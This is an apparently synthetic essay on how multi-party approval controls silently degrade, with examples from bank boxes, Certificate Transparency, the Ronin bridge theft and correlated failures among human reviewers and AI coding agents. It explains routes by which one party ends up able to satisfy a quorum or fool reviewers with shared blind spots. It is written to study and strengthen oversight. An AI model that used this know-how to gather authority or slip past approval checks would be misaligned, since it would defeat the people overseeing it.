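# Detecting silent degradation in multi-party oversight controls

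## What approval by several parties is meant to guarantee

Multi-party approval requires two or more parties to approve an action before it can run. Banks use it for large payments, software companies for code changes, and armed forces for nuclear weapons. The aim is to prevent one dishonest, deceived or careless person from doing serious damage alone. But the rule can stop protecting anyone even while requests still arrive, approvers still approve them and the log still records their names. Silent degradation occurs when a control loses a condition it depends on but the signals people normally watch stay the same.

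### Keys, clerks and code

The simplest example of two-person control is a safe-deposit box with two locks. The customer holds one key, the bank holds the other, and neither can open the box alone. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found that the arrangement was in ordinary commercial use by 1914. In a court case from that time, an Illinois company said that access to its boxes required "the joint act of the customer and the Company".

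Finance uses a closely related control called segregation of duties, which splits a task so that no one person can carry out all its steps. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. Both clerks may hold both permissions and swap roles between payments, as long as neither releases a payment they entered.

In software, approval by several parties usually takes the form of code review before release. The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for showing how software was produced, requires two trusted people to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. The author of the change can be one of the two. SLSA (2025) proposed this level in April.

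All three are cases of a k-of-n quorum, a rule that requires approval from k of the n parties entitled to give it. A code review by any two of thirty engineers is a 2-of-30 quorum. Cryptographers can also build a quorum into a secret itself. Pedersen describes a scheme, proposed by Adi Shamir in 1979, that splits a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it but k−1 reveal nothing. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, protects a recovery key this way, and at least five shareholders must combine their shares to use it. However, the scheme cannot stop one person from collecting five shares.

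### Where the idea comes from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included separation of privilege among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organizations or people can each hold a key. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. They credited the observation to R. Needham, who had made it in 1973, and cited bank boxes and nuclear launch as existing uses of the principle.

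David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the idea to commercial computing in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military policy focused mostly on secrecy, but for businesses, preventing falsified books is at least as important. The two main parts of their integrity model are therefore a rule that users may change important data only through certified programs, and separation of duty, which divides an operation among different people. In its simplest form, separation of duty bars anyone who may certify such a program from running it.

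The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also drew objections. Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duty but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. A system can therefore enforce separation of duty without following Clark and Wilson's model.

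Dual authorization and separation of duties are both standard controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and a minor release in August 2025 changed neither. Dual authorization requires two authorized individuals to approve a chosen command or action before it can execute. Separation of duties requires an organization to identify which duties need separating and set access rights to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, and that violations can span several systems, so looking at one system at a time may miss them.

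Two quick clicks on an "approve" button would satisfy the dual-authorization wording. NIST's glossary entry for *two-person control*, which is about guarding material, is stricter and requires each person to be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". Pedersen noticed the same shift in nuclear practice. A 1979 naval report listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material, while Air Force instructions dating from at least 1993 also require each person present to be able to detect a wrong act quickly. Even the stricter wording only requires the ability to detect a problem, and an approver who has that ability may still not look at the request.

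### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for requiring k approvals out of n is based on what must have happened if a harmful action still goes through, and it holds only under four conditions.

Coverage means that every route to the action passes through the approval rule. If coverage holds, the harmful action can run only if k approvals arrive. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general principle complete mediation and applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A designer thinking about everyday use is most likely to overlook the first four.

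Separateness means that no party can produce or command another party's approval. When it holds, k approvals mean that k different parties each chose to approve. In a 1904 report that Pedersen recovered, a committee of the American bankers' association complained that attendants often took out and replaced safe deposit boxes while "handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight. The boxes still had two locks, but one person was opening both. The committee attributed the habit to courtesy on one side and laziness on the other.

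The examination condition requires each approver to judge the request itself, not another approver's verdict. If a harmful request is approved under this condition, each of the k parties either missed the harm or saw it and approved anyway. SLSA protects this condition by requiring that the system clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do, and that approval apply to the final version, so edits made during review must also be reviewed.

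Error independence is the condition that approvers do not make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce. The first three conditions are enough to show that k parties failed or colluded, but error independence determines how much protection requiring k approvals provides. Let p be the chance that one approver misses a given harmful request. If errors are independent, the chance that k chosen approvers all miss it is p^k. With two approvers and p at one in ten, that chance is one in a hundred. If both approvers always miss the same requests, it stays at one in ten.

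The p^k figure also assumes that the request goes to k approvers and no further. Many systems let a requester ask anyone on the list and ignore those who decline. In that case the relevant chance is that at least k of all n parties would miss the harm:

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If two approvals are needed from a list of ten people and p is still one in ten, this probability is about 26 percent. All four conditions hold in this example, yet the rule is far weaker than "two people must approve" suggests. An organization that lengthens its list of approvers to avoid delays weakens the rule, unless a refusal blocks the request.

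If the four conditions hold, a harmful action needs at least k parties to fail or collude. How reassuring this is depends on how rare collusion is. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states the usual assumption that malicious collusion between two or more authorized people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. This seems right as a generalization, but it depends on how people behave, and no design can guarantee it. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

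Coercion is another limit. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured an accelerant over the only two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault, and left with three tons of gold. An insider had told them which two guards to threaten. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials, who had vault keys, let the robbers in. Pedersen opens with these robberies as defeats of the safeguard. They were, but they are also consistent with the argument, since in each case the robbers had to find and coerce two people. The rule sets a minimum number of people that an attacker must subvert, and some attackers are willing to subvert that many.

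### The premise about today

The argument also requires the four conditions to hold at the moment of approval, a premise that most statements of it leave out. Saltzer and Schroeder omit it when they write that, once the keys are in separate hands, the protection applies "from then on". This is true only while the keys stay in separate hands. Evidence about the conditions usually dates from when somebody designed, configured or audited the rule, but the conclusion is about a request that arrives later. An approval log does little to close this gap because, although it is good evidence that k approvals arrived, it is poor evidence that k different people gave them.

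SLSA is unusual in stating openly that a technical control counts as effective only if it runs continuously from a specific revision (a fixed snapshot of the code). If someone turns two-party review off and a change enters in the meantime, the claim lapses. The organization then has to establish it again from a new revision, and the new claim does not cover earlier revisions. This rule deals with a control that someone has switched off, but it helps less when the control stays on and one reviewer approves whatever the other has approved, because the setting has not changed.

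### What counts as silent degradation

A control has silently degraded when it has lost a condition it depends on but the signals that people normally watch have not changed. Those signals are mostly things like completed requests, logged approvals and an absence of complaints.

Saltzer and Schroeder explained why this sort of loss is easy to miss. When a mechanism wrongly refuses access, someone who needs that access notices and reports the problem. When it wrongly permits access, the failure "may go unnoticed in normal use", because people rarely try to do what the mechanism should forbid. Honest users of a rule that requires two approvals may therefore never discover that one has become enough, although they would quickly notice if two no longer were.

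The Great Gold Robbery of 1855 shows how long the second kind of ignorance can last. A railway company was carrying £12,000 in gold coin from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and it kept the keys apart so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Edward Ager obtained a wax impression of one key from a contact inside the company and made an impression of the other, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. One man could then open safes that were meant to require two, while both original keys were still where they belonged. Officials in Boulogne discovered the theft almost at once, when they weighed the boxes and found one about forty pounds light. The company learned of the copied keys only when Ager confessed, sixteen months later by Pedersen's account.

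In an open failure, by contrast, the signals change. If the approval server crashes and releases stop, or a customer loses a key and cannot open the box, people know something is wrong and start to repair it.

A break-in from outside can leave every condition intact until the attackers arrive. At Brink's-Mat, the knowledge and the keys were still divided between two guards on the morning of the robbery, and nobody doubted afterwards what had happened. The two categories can overlap, since Ager's key-copying was also an attack. His case counts as silent degradation because it left a two-lock safe that one person could open and that everyone else still trusted. Malice, neglect and a well-meant shortcut can all produce that state.

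A recorded relaxation gives up a condition deliberately and leaves a trace that others can find. SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates software components, from two-party review. NIST allows an override of access controls in defined emergencies if there is an audit record. Where an agency is too small to divide a job, the Missouri Office of Administration calls for compensating controls such as closer auditing. These choices may be unwise, but the people responsible can know about them. If people stop receiving the record, the relaxation begins to resemble silent degradation.

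### Three hard cases

An approver may leave the organization while their account still counts towards the quorum. This becomes silent degradation once another approver is able to use the account, whether or not anyone has, because separateness concerns what a party can do. Until then it is a hazard that is easy to remove. The owner's absence also makes misuse easier to hide, since a current employee would find their login broken if a colleague reset the password, but someone who has left would not notice. NIST calls for a periodic review of whether users still need their privileges, and warns that when someone leaves a group, the system may not withdraw access until that person next tries to use it.

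When two approvers marry, no account, permission or setting changes, and both may still read every request with care. The marriage itself breaks none of the four conditions, but it is a reason to check how the couple behave. If one spouse now approves on the other's word, the examination condition fails, and if one can insist on the other's approval, the separateness condition fails. The marriage also bears on the assumption that collusion is rare, which is not one of the four conditions, and on the risk of coercion, because a threat to one spouse can be used to command both. Pedersen found that the historical sources on two-person control called for honest and prudent employees but took no account of family bonds that someone could exploit. Many colleagues may know about the wedding, yet the people who maintain the list of approvers may never connect it with the quorum. "Signals people normally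 watch" therefore has to mean the signals watched by those responsible for the control.

The last case is a rule that was never switched on. The policy requires two approvals and everyone believes the system enforces it, but nobody ever enabled the setting. Coverage never held and so could not be lost, which by the definition makes this a faulty installation rather than a degradation. SLSA makes the same distinction, since a claim about a control can begin only at the first revision made under it. In daily use, however, the two are very hard to tell apart. Staff who know the policy will keep collecting two approvals out of habit, and the log will look the same as it would under a working rule. Comparing today's settings with last year's would show no difference. Trying to run a harmless request with one approval would expose the fault at once, and would work equally well on a rule that had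 lapsed the week before.

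## Independence between approvers

"Independence" between two approvers can mean separateness or error independence, and a pair can have one without the other. Two accountants from rival firms have no power over each other, but they may both overlook the same kind of fraud if they learned from the same manual. Two directors with very different backgrounds may catch different problems in ordinary work and still both sign whatever the owner tells them to.

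Separateness and error independence also require different evidence. Separateness depends on who holds which keys, accounts and shares, so someone can in principle establish it before any request arrives. Error independence is harder to see in advance, and the best evidence comes from comparing what the approvers missed.

### The smallest controlling group

The number of approvals is a poor measure of independence if one person can supply several of them. A better measure is the size of the smallest controlling group, meaning the fewest parties who can satisfy the quorum using all the authority they hold. In a sound k-of-n rule, this number is k.

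If a payment needs three approvals from five accounts, A to E, and five people hold one account each, the smallest group that can release it is three people. If one person controls both A and B, that person needs only one more approval, from the holder of C, D or E. Two people can then release the payment, although the log still shows three names on every payment.

Expanding the list to seven accounts would not help, because the person with two accounts would still need only one partner and would have more people to choose from. Requiring four approvals would bring the smallest controlling group back to three people.

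When each account has exactly one controller, the calculation only requires ranking people by how many accounts they control and adding the counts from the top until the total reaches k. If several people can use the same account, this method can give the wrong answer, since the top two people may control the same accounts. A program then has to try the combinations, which is quick for a quorum of ordinary size.

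The difficult part is finding out who can act under each approver's name. In the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, once the thief had copies of both keys to the railway's safe, the number of people needed to open it fell from two to one, but the company's list of keyholders stayed the same.

### Separateness that a program can check

Web certificates are a good example of a public rule requiring separateness, because browsers have to apply the rule automatically to every site. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain. Browsers accept it if a certificate authority they trust has signed it, so an authority that lies or makes a mistake can let an impostor pass as a bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs meant to expose wrongly issued certificates. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish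 the certificate. Chrome rejects certificates that lack enough timestamps.

A timestamp does not mean that anyone judged the certificate to be genuine, but the arrangement works like a quorum because several parties must cooperate to keep a certificate secret. According to the web-security firm Hardenize, an authority and two log operators could in theory collude to produce a certificate that browsers accept and the public never sees. Fewer parties would be needed if the authority also ran one of the logs.

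Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two different logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. In both cases, at least two of the timestamps must come from distinct log operators. Operators count as distinct if they have separate entries in a file that Google publishes, so the browser only has to compare two entries. Android applies the same two-operator rule.

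Chrome's rule does not consider who issued the certificate. According to the *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, which tracked log use in 2026, the certificate authority Sectigo relies on one of Google's logs and one of its own. This satisfies the rule, but only two companies, Sectigo and Google, would have to cooperate to produce a secret Sectigo certificate, while a reader of the policy might expect three.

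Chrome adopted this definition after giving up on a more ambitious one. Its original plan required independent logs, meaning logs that did not share infrastructure or administrative access. In *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update*, Chrome engineer Sleevi (2015) proposed dropping this requirement before Chrome had begun to enforce it. Sleevi pointed out that the definition did not make clear how to treat two logs with the same cloud host, internet provider, legal jurisdiction or hardware vendor. Under the proposal, Chrome would accept any qualifying logs as long as one of them belonged to Google.

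Sigbjørn Vik of Opera objected that this gave a single company too much control over the web. Vik thought it mattered more for a log to be independent of the certificate authority than of other logs, and suggested that authorities, which already have contracts and audits, could declare that they had no interest in a given log. Sleevi replied that nobody can produce evidence that a relationship does not exist. He asked whether anyone would even know if the same board of directors ran two logs through separate holding companies, or if the operators of one log were married to the operators of the other.

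Chrome required a Google log until 2022. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that two distinct operators would be enough for certificates issued from 15 April of that year. The stated reason for keeping more than one operator was resilience, in case an operator had a company-wide incident or decided to stop running logs. O'Brien does not mention collusion in that explanation, although the rule also makes collusion harder.

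### When one operator buys another

A sale tests the definition, because the two logs carry on exactly as before while one company gains control of both.

If the companies disclose the sale, the rule can account for it. *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome & Changes to CT Enforcement Window* (O'Brien, 2021) introduced a field that records a log's previous operators and when each one stopped running it. Chrome checks the date in each timestamp and counts whoever ran the log on that date. Older certificates therefore keep working after a sale, which seems reasonable, since two separate companies did make those promises. However, the logs write the dates themselves, so a buyer with both signing keys could in principle put an old date on a new timestamp.

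A concealed sale is much harder to deal with. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, bought its Israeli competitor StartCom without telling the browser makers. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* dates WoSign's full ownership to 1 November 2015. WoSign later called the purchase an "equity investment" and said the two companies were managed independently, although WoSign's chief executive was also StartCom's sole director.

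Both companies also ran certificate logs. In August 2016, almost ten months after the purchase, Chrome's developers added StartCom's log to a list that already included WoSign's. Smith (2016), in *Add StartCom log to list of known CT Logs*, noted that the log had just passed 90 days of compliance monitoring. Sleevi, who had asked the year before whether anyone would know, approved the change and questioned only a prefix in the log's network address. Sleevi had little reason to object, since a log can pass every test regardless of who owns it.

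Under today's wording, with separate entries for the two companies, timestamps from their logs would have counted as coming from distinct operators. WoSign could have issued a certificate and supplied both timestamps itself, so the smallest controlling group would have been one. It could not do this in 2016 because Chrome still required a timestamp from a Google log. Vik's objection to that rule was fair, but the rule, though cruder, was safer in this case.

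Technical evidence helped expose the connection between StartCom and WoSign. According to Mozilla, a security investigator changed one parameter in a request to a StartCom service in July 2016 and received certificates from WoSign. Google (2016) concluded that StartCom had replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and issuance systems with WoSign's, and that the managers of both companies had tried to mislead the browser community. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from either company.

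WoSign's and StartCom's logs stayed on the list for more than another year. *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (O'Brien, 2018) announced the removal of WoSign's log in January 2018, and O'Brien posted a separate notice about StartCom's three minutes later. Each notice cited certificates that the log's operator had promised to publish but had not published on time.

Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a company that applies to run logs now asserts, by applying, that it is organizationally independent of every existing operator, and it must tell Chrome as soon as possible if that changes. This is close to the declaration that Vik wanted. It makes a lie easier to punish, but Chrome still has only the companies' word. Mozilla depends on their word too, because it recognizes logs from Chrome's list and has no separate application process, according to its *SecurityEngineering/Certificate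 Transparency*.

### Separation by distance

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has defined another kind of separation in kilometres. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by looking for an agreed random value on the website. An attacker who diverts internet traffic bound for the site can answer the check in the owner's place. A local diversion may fool a check made from one place but not those made from others, so the Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which no member voted against, required authorities to repeat many of these checks from several places.

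Under the current rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), two locations are distinct if they are at least 500 km apart in a straight line. Since 15 June 2026 an authority has had to use at least four remote locations as well as its primary one, and the minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026. At most one remote location may fail to confirm the result, or two if the authority uses six or more. The locations that confirm it must span the territories of at least two Regional Internet Registries, the bodies that allocate internet addresses. Locations may not share a cache of domain lookups, because one poisoned answer could then count several times.

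The quorum is the primary location plus three of four others, soon to be four of five. An authority that chooses to use six needs four of them. Using six tolerates more faults but gives an attacker more combinations to target, as a longer list of approvers does.

The rule does not require the locations to have different operators. If the cloud company that hosts two of them bought the company that hosts the rest, the distances between locations would not change and the check would still pass. Common ownership matters little for the attack that the Forum had in mind, since an outsider would still have to divert traffic in several regions, but an administrator at the cloud company might be able to alter every answer. The Forum also leaves the computers that run these checks largely outside the audits it requires of certificate authorities.

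The 500 km rule therefore mainly protects against shared errors, using distance as a stand-in for independence. Chrome's operator rule protects less well against such errors. Hardenize observed that most logs ran the same software, so a single serious flaw could compromise several of them even if their operators were unconnected. Since April 2025 Chrome has also accepted logs built to a second specification, which allows for different software.

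### How much a shared mistake costs

Let p again be the chance that one reviewer misses a given harmful request, and let φ (phi) be the correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same requests. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + φp(1−p)

The definition of covariance implies that the chance of two reviewers both missing a problem is the product of their separate miss rates plus the covariance of their misses. If both reviewers have the same miss rate p, that covariance is φp(1−p), where φ is the correlation between their misses.

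If each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful requests (p = 0.10) and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same request 1 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.4 between their errors raises this to 4.6 percent. When one reviewer has missed a harmful request, the other misses it 46 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent.

A related formula gives the effective number of votes among k reviewers, where φ is the average correlation over all pairs:

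effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

The effective number of reviewers is the number of unrelated reviewers whose average verdict would be as steady as this group's. As the group size k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between any two reviewers' verdicts. With φ at 0.4, even a hundred reviewers are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 unrelated ones.

| Correlation φ | Both miss, p = 0.10 | Both miss, p = 0.01 | Effective votes, k = 2 | Effective votes, k = 10 |
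| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 1.82 | 5.26 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% | 1.43 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correlation between reviewers matters most, in relative terms, when the individual reviewers are good. If each reviewer misses one harmful request in a hundred (the p = 0.01 column), a correlation of only 0.1 makes a joint miss about eleven times as likely as it would be if their misses were independent. If each misses one in ten, the same correlation makes a joint miss slightly less than twice as likely.

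Both formulas have limits. Effective votes describe an average, so substituting 1.43 for k in p^k gives 3.7 percent instead of the correct 4.6 percent. Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often three or more reviewers all miss the same request. If three reviewers each miss one request in ten and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the chance that all three miss could be anything from zero to 4.6 percent, depending on whether the three share one blind spot or each pair has its own.

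### Why separate people fail together

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers have had no contact, such as a conversation or a common teacher. Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software written by separate teams, showed that errors will be correlated if some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Suppose one in five harmful requests is hard. Each of two reviewers has a 50 percent chance of missing a hard request and never misses an easy one, so each misses 10 percent overall. Their results on hard requests are independent, so a quarter of those requests get past both reviewers. That is 5 percent of all harmful requests, five times the 1 percent predicted by p², and φ is about 0.44.

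The general formula replaces the single number p with a chance of failure for each input. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes b(x) for the chance that a builder introduces a flaw when handling input x, and t(x) for the chance that a tester then fails to notice it. The share of cases in which a flaw escapes is

E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over the inputs that actually arrive. If builder and tester find the same inputs difficult, the covariance is positive and more flaws escape than the two separate averages suggest.

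Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a pair of parties and the mix of inputs they handle, not of either party alone. A tester can be independent of one builder but not of another. The mix also matters. In the example above, an attacker who knows which requests are hard will send only those and get past both reviewers one time in four. A correlation calculated from last year's requests would not show this risk, even though the reviewers have not changed.

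IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, calls for testers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Ghanem argues that such organizational boundaries are not enough, because two companies can meet all three requirements and still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots. To measure this overlap, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a tester misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared errors.

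The ratio can also fall below 1. Littlewood and Miller showed that if different inputs are difficult for two methods, the covariance can be negative, in which case the pair does better than two unrelated reviewers would. A careful reader and an automated test suite might be such a pair, but confirming this would require measurement.

### Twenty-seven programs, then forty-eight

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each write a version of the Launch Interceptor Program, which decides from a set of radar points whether to authorize the launch of an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Later work traced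 most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, particularly in the geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and gave each the original specification. They then tested the 48 programs that passed a 200-case screening on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if errors had been independent.

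Using different agent systems made surprisingly little difference to how often versions failed together. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

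Yet combining versions did help. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let the majority decide each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for a single version to 131 for a group. Sixty-eight percent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56 percent of single versions.

The drop in the average overstates the improvement, because one very bad version failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-version average would be about 173. The published totals match exactly if 18 versions share a fault that affects 419 cases and two others share a fault that affects ten. On that reading, voting removed every failure unique to one version and left the shared ones in place. A randomly chosen version has the main fault 37.5 percent of the time, and a majority of a group of three has it 31 percent of the time, so voting reduces failures from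 that fault only slightly.

This also closely matches the situation Eckhardt and Lee described. On 419 inputs in a million, more than a third of the programs fail, and on nearly all the other inputs, hardly any do. The experiment used a single specification and one run of each configuration, so repeating it would probably change the exact numbers.

### What imperfect independence still buys

Results from the same 48 programs suggest that requiring unanimous approval can improve safety more than majority voting does. When any refusal blocks a request, a harmful request gets through only if every approver misses it. All three members have the main fault in 816 of the 17,296 groups, or 4.7 percent. Requiring all three to agree therefore reduced exposure to the shared fault about eightfold, even though their errors were correlated, while a majority vote barely reduced it. The comparison with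 approvers is loose, because the programs gave wrong answers rather than bad approvals, and a rule that lets any one reviewer refuse will also block more harmless requests.

Under the formula for two reviewers, a second reviewer whose errors correlate at 0.4 with the first's cuts the miss rate from 10 percent to 4.6 percent. That is well above the 1 percent an organization might have assumed if it treated the errors as independent, but it more than halves the number of harmful requests that get through. For most dangerous actions, this reduction probably justifies adding a second reviewer.

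Reducing the correlation between reviewers often helps more than adding people. Two reviewers at φ = 0.1 have 1.82 effective votes, more than three reviewers at φ = 0.4, who have 1.67. A check that uses different information or a different method, such as a mathematical proof or an automated analyser, therefore tends to add more protection than another colleague with the same training. An organization can also lose protection even if the number of reviewers stays the same, because the correlation rises if reviewers begin to read each other's verdicts first, or if AI judges with similar blind spots replace people who had different ones.

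All these gains assume that each approver is honestly trying to catch the problem. If one dishonest person controls both accounts, the chance that both let the harm through is 100 percent, however different the two approvers named in the log are. A correlation of 0.4 weakens a two-person rule, but when the smallest controlling group is one person, the rule gives no protection against that person.

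## Inherited and delegated authority

Inherited authority is power to act or approve that comes through a group, role, delegation or tool rather than by direct grant. It can give one person both approvals on a payment, which few organizations would knowingly allow. A list of approvers normally shows only direct grants, so it can stay correct even after one person on it has gained the means to approve as someone else.

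### How one person comes to hold two approvals

Administrators often give permissions to groups rather than to individual accounts, and many systems let one group belong to another. Everyone in the inner group then gets the outer group's permissions, including any that an administrator adds years later. Role hierarchies have a similar effect, since a senior role includes the permissions of the roles below it. If the finance director's role sits above both the role that enters payments and the role that releases them, the director can do both, whether or not anyone intended it.

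Employees also accumulate old access when they change roles. Someone who moves from purchasing to payments asks for the new access on the first day because they can't do the job without it. The old access doesn't interfere with anyone's work, so it tends to stay. Temporary delegation, such as cover for a manager on holiday, tends to outlast its purpose for the same reason.

A service account belongs to a program, such as one that pays salaries overnight, and several people may know its password or be able to start jobs under its name. An approval from a shared account shows that someone with access acted, but not who. Scripts and AI agents often run with the permissions of whoever started them, so anyone who can influence them can use that person's authority. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization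 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that AI agents have brought it back. The person who requests a task, the agent that chooses the action and the software that holds the credentials may all be different parties.

Some people have no approval rights but can change who has them. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, an accounting firm's guidance for internal auditors, warns that the ability to change approval paths or to build and trigger bots can create the same weakness as two conflicting permissions. An administrator who can reset two approvers' passwords poses much the same risk. A count of the smallest controlling group may be too high if it leaves these people out.

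### Four reasonable grants

Suppose a company requires approval from two different accounts before a payment leaves the bank. Priya, Omar and Lena each have an account that can approve. Over the next year, administrators make four changes.

| Month | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | The payroll service account may approve payments | Salaries go out at night, and the payment system cannot limit the permission to salaries |
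| March | The Operations group may run jobs as the payroll account | Staff on call need to restart failed salary runs |
| June | The Month-End group becomes a member of Operations | Staff who close the monthly accounts need to read job logs |
| September | Priya joins Month-End | A colleague is on leave |

The first three changes leave the smallest controlling group at two people. After March, anyone in Operations can start a job that approves a payment as the payroll account, but nobody in Operations is an approver, so they still need Priya, Omar or Lena to give the other approval. In September the number falls to one, because Priya can approve a payment from her own account and then approve it again as the payroll account, which she reaches through Month-End and Operations.

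The manager who signs off on the September change sees a request to add one person to an accounting group for a couple of weeks. To spot the problem, the manager would have to trace three more links that other people created for other reasons. A report of the accounts that can approve payments would list the same four as in January. If Priya did release a payment alone, the log would show two different accounts, as the rule requires.

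Removing any one of the four links would bring the number back to two. The March grant is probably the best to change, because Operations needs to restart a salary run but doesn't need to decide what is in it.

### The Ronin bridge

A single forgotten delegation made the Ronin theft of 2022 possible. Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge let users move currency between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and held their deposits in the meantime. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and every withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis chose five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain.

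Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators and needed only one more signature to release funds. Although every withdrawal carried five signatures, the smallest group that could release funds had at most two members.

In November 2021, heavy traffic led Sky Mavis to ask for help from the Axie DAO, which was linked to the game and ran one of the other validators. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist so that the company could sign various transactions on its behalf and offer users free transactions. From then on, anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could obtain five signatures, enough for a single party to take control. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access.

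Ronin's postmortem, *Back to Building*, reports that attackers sent Sky Mavis staff targeted phishing messages and compromised one employee. They used that person's access to enter the company's systems and take over its four validators, then obtained the DAO's signature through a server that handled the free transactions. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

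Five valid keys had signed both withdrawals, so the bridge accepted them. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and learned of the theft six days later, on 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. By then the unused delegation had been in place for about three months, and it might have lasted much longer without the theft.

The small number of validators, which Ronin named as the root cause, seems to be only part of the explanation. One company held four of the nine keys and could use a fifth. Keys held by nine separate parties would have been much harder to steal. Adding validators helps only if other parties run them and the signing threshold also rises.

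Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five signatures to eight as soon as it discovered the theft. At that threshold, attackers with the same five keys would have had to subvert three more organizations, if the remaining four validators had separate owners. But two stalled validators can now stop all withdrawals, and stalled validators were the reason for the original threshold of five. The security roadmap in the postmortem also promised audits, staff training and authorization of every connection, but it had no specific item for finding and withdrawing old delegations.

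### Checking separation by program

Computer scientists have studied how to check that nobody holds too much authority, mostly in systems that assign permissions through roles. Static segregation of duties forbids anyone from holding two conflicting permissions. Dynamic segregation lets a person hold both but not use both on the same task, as with the clerks who swap roles between payments. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) explains that the list of who has which role is enough to check static segregation. Compliance with dynamic segregation depends on what people do while the system is running, so the software has to check each user's identity as well as their role.

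Static and dynamic separation-of-duty checks both have gaps. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, gives the example of Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then receives the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, but a static check would miss this because he never holds both permissions at once. A dynamic check would catch Bob because it keeps a history of each order, but it would miss Priya, who gives two approvals herself from different accounts.

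A common standard for role-based systems also includes a weaker rule that some people call dynamic segregation of duties. It stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can end one session and start another, so the rule does not separate duties.

Their formal definition of a static policy lists the n permissions needed for a task and sets the minimum number of people, k, who must take part. The system is safe if no k−1 users together hold all n permissions:

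perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}, for every choice of k−1 users

For example, buying goods might involve four permissions (to order, record the invoice, confirm delivery and pay), and the policy might require at least three people to share them. If Alice can confirm delivery and pay, and Bob can order and record invoices, the system is unsafe because the two of them can complete a purchase, even though neither holds enough permissions to look suspicious alone.

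Li and colleagues proved that checking this condition is coNP-complete in general. Confirming that a named group breaks the policy is quick, but proving that no such group exists may require a very long search, and no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses the set covering problem, which asks whether a given number of sets can together include every item on a list, and treats each user as a set of permissions.

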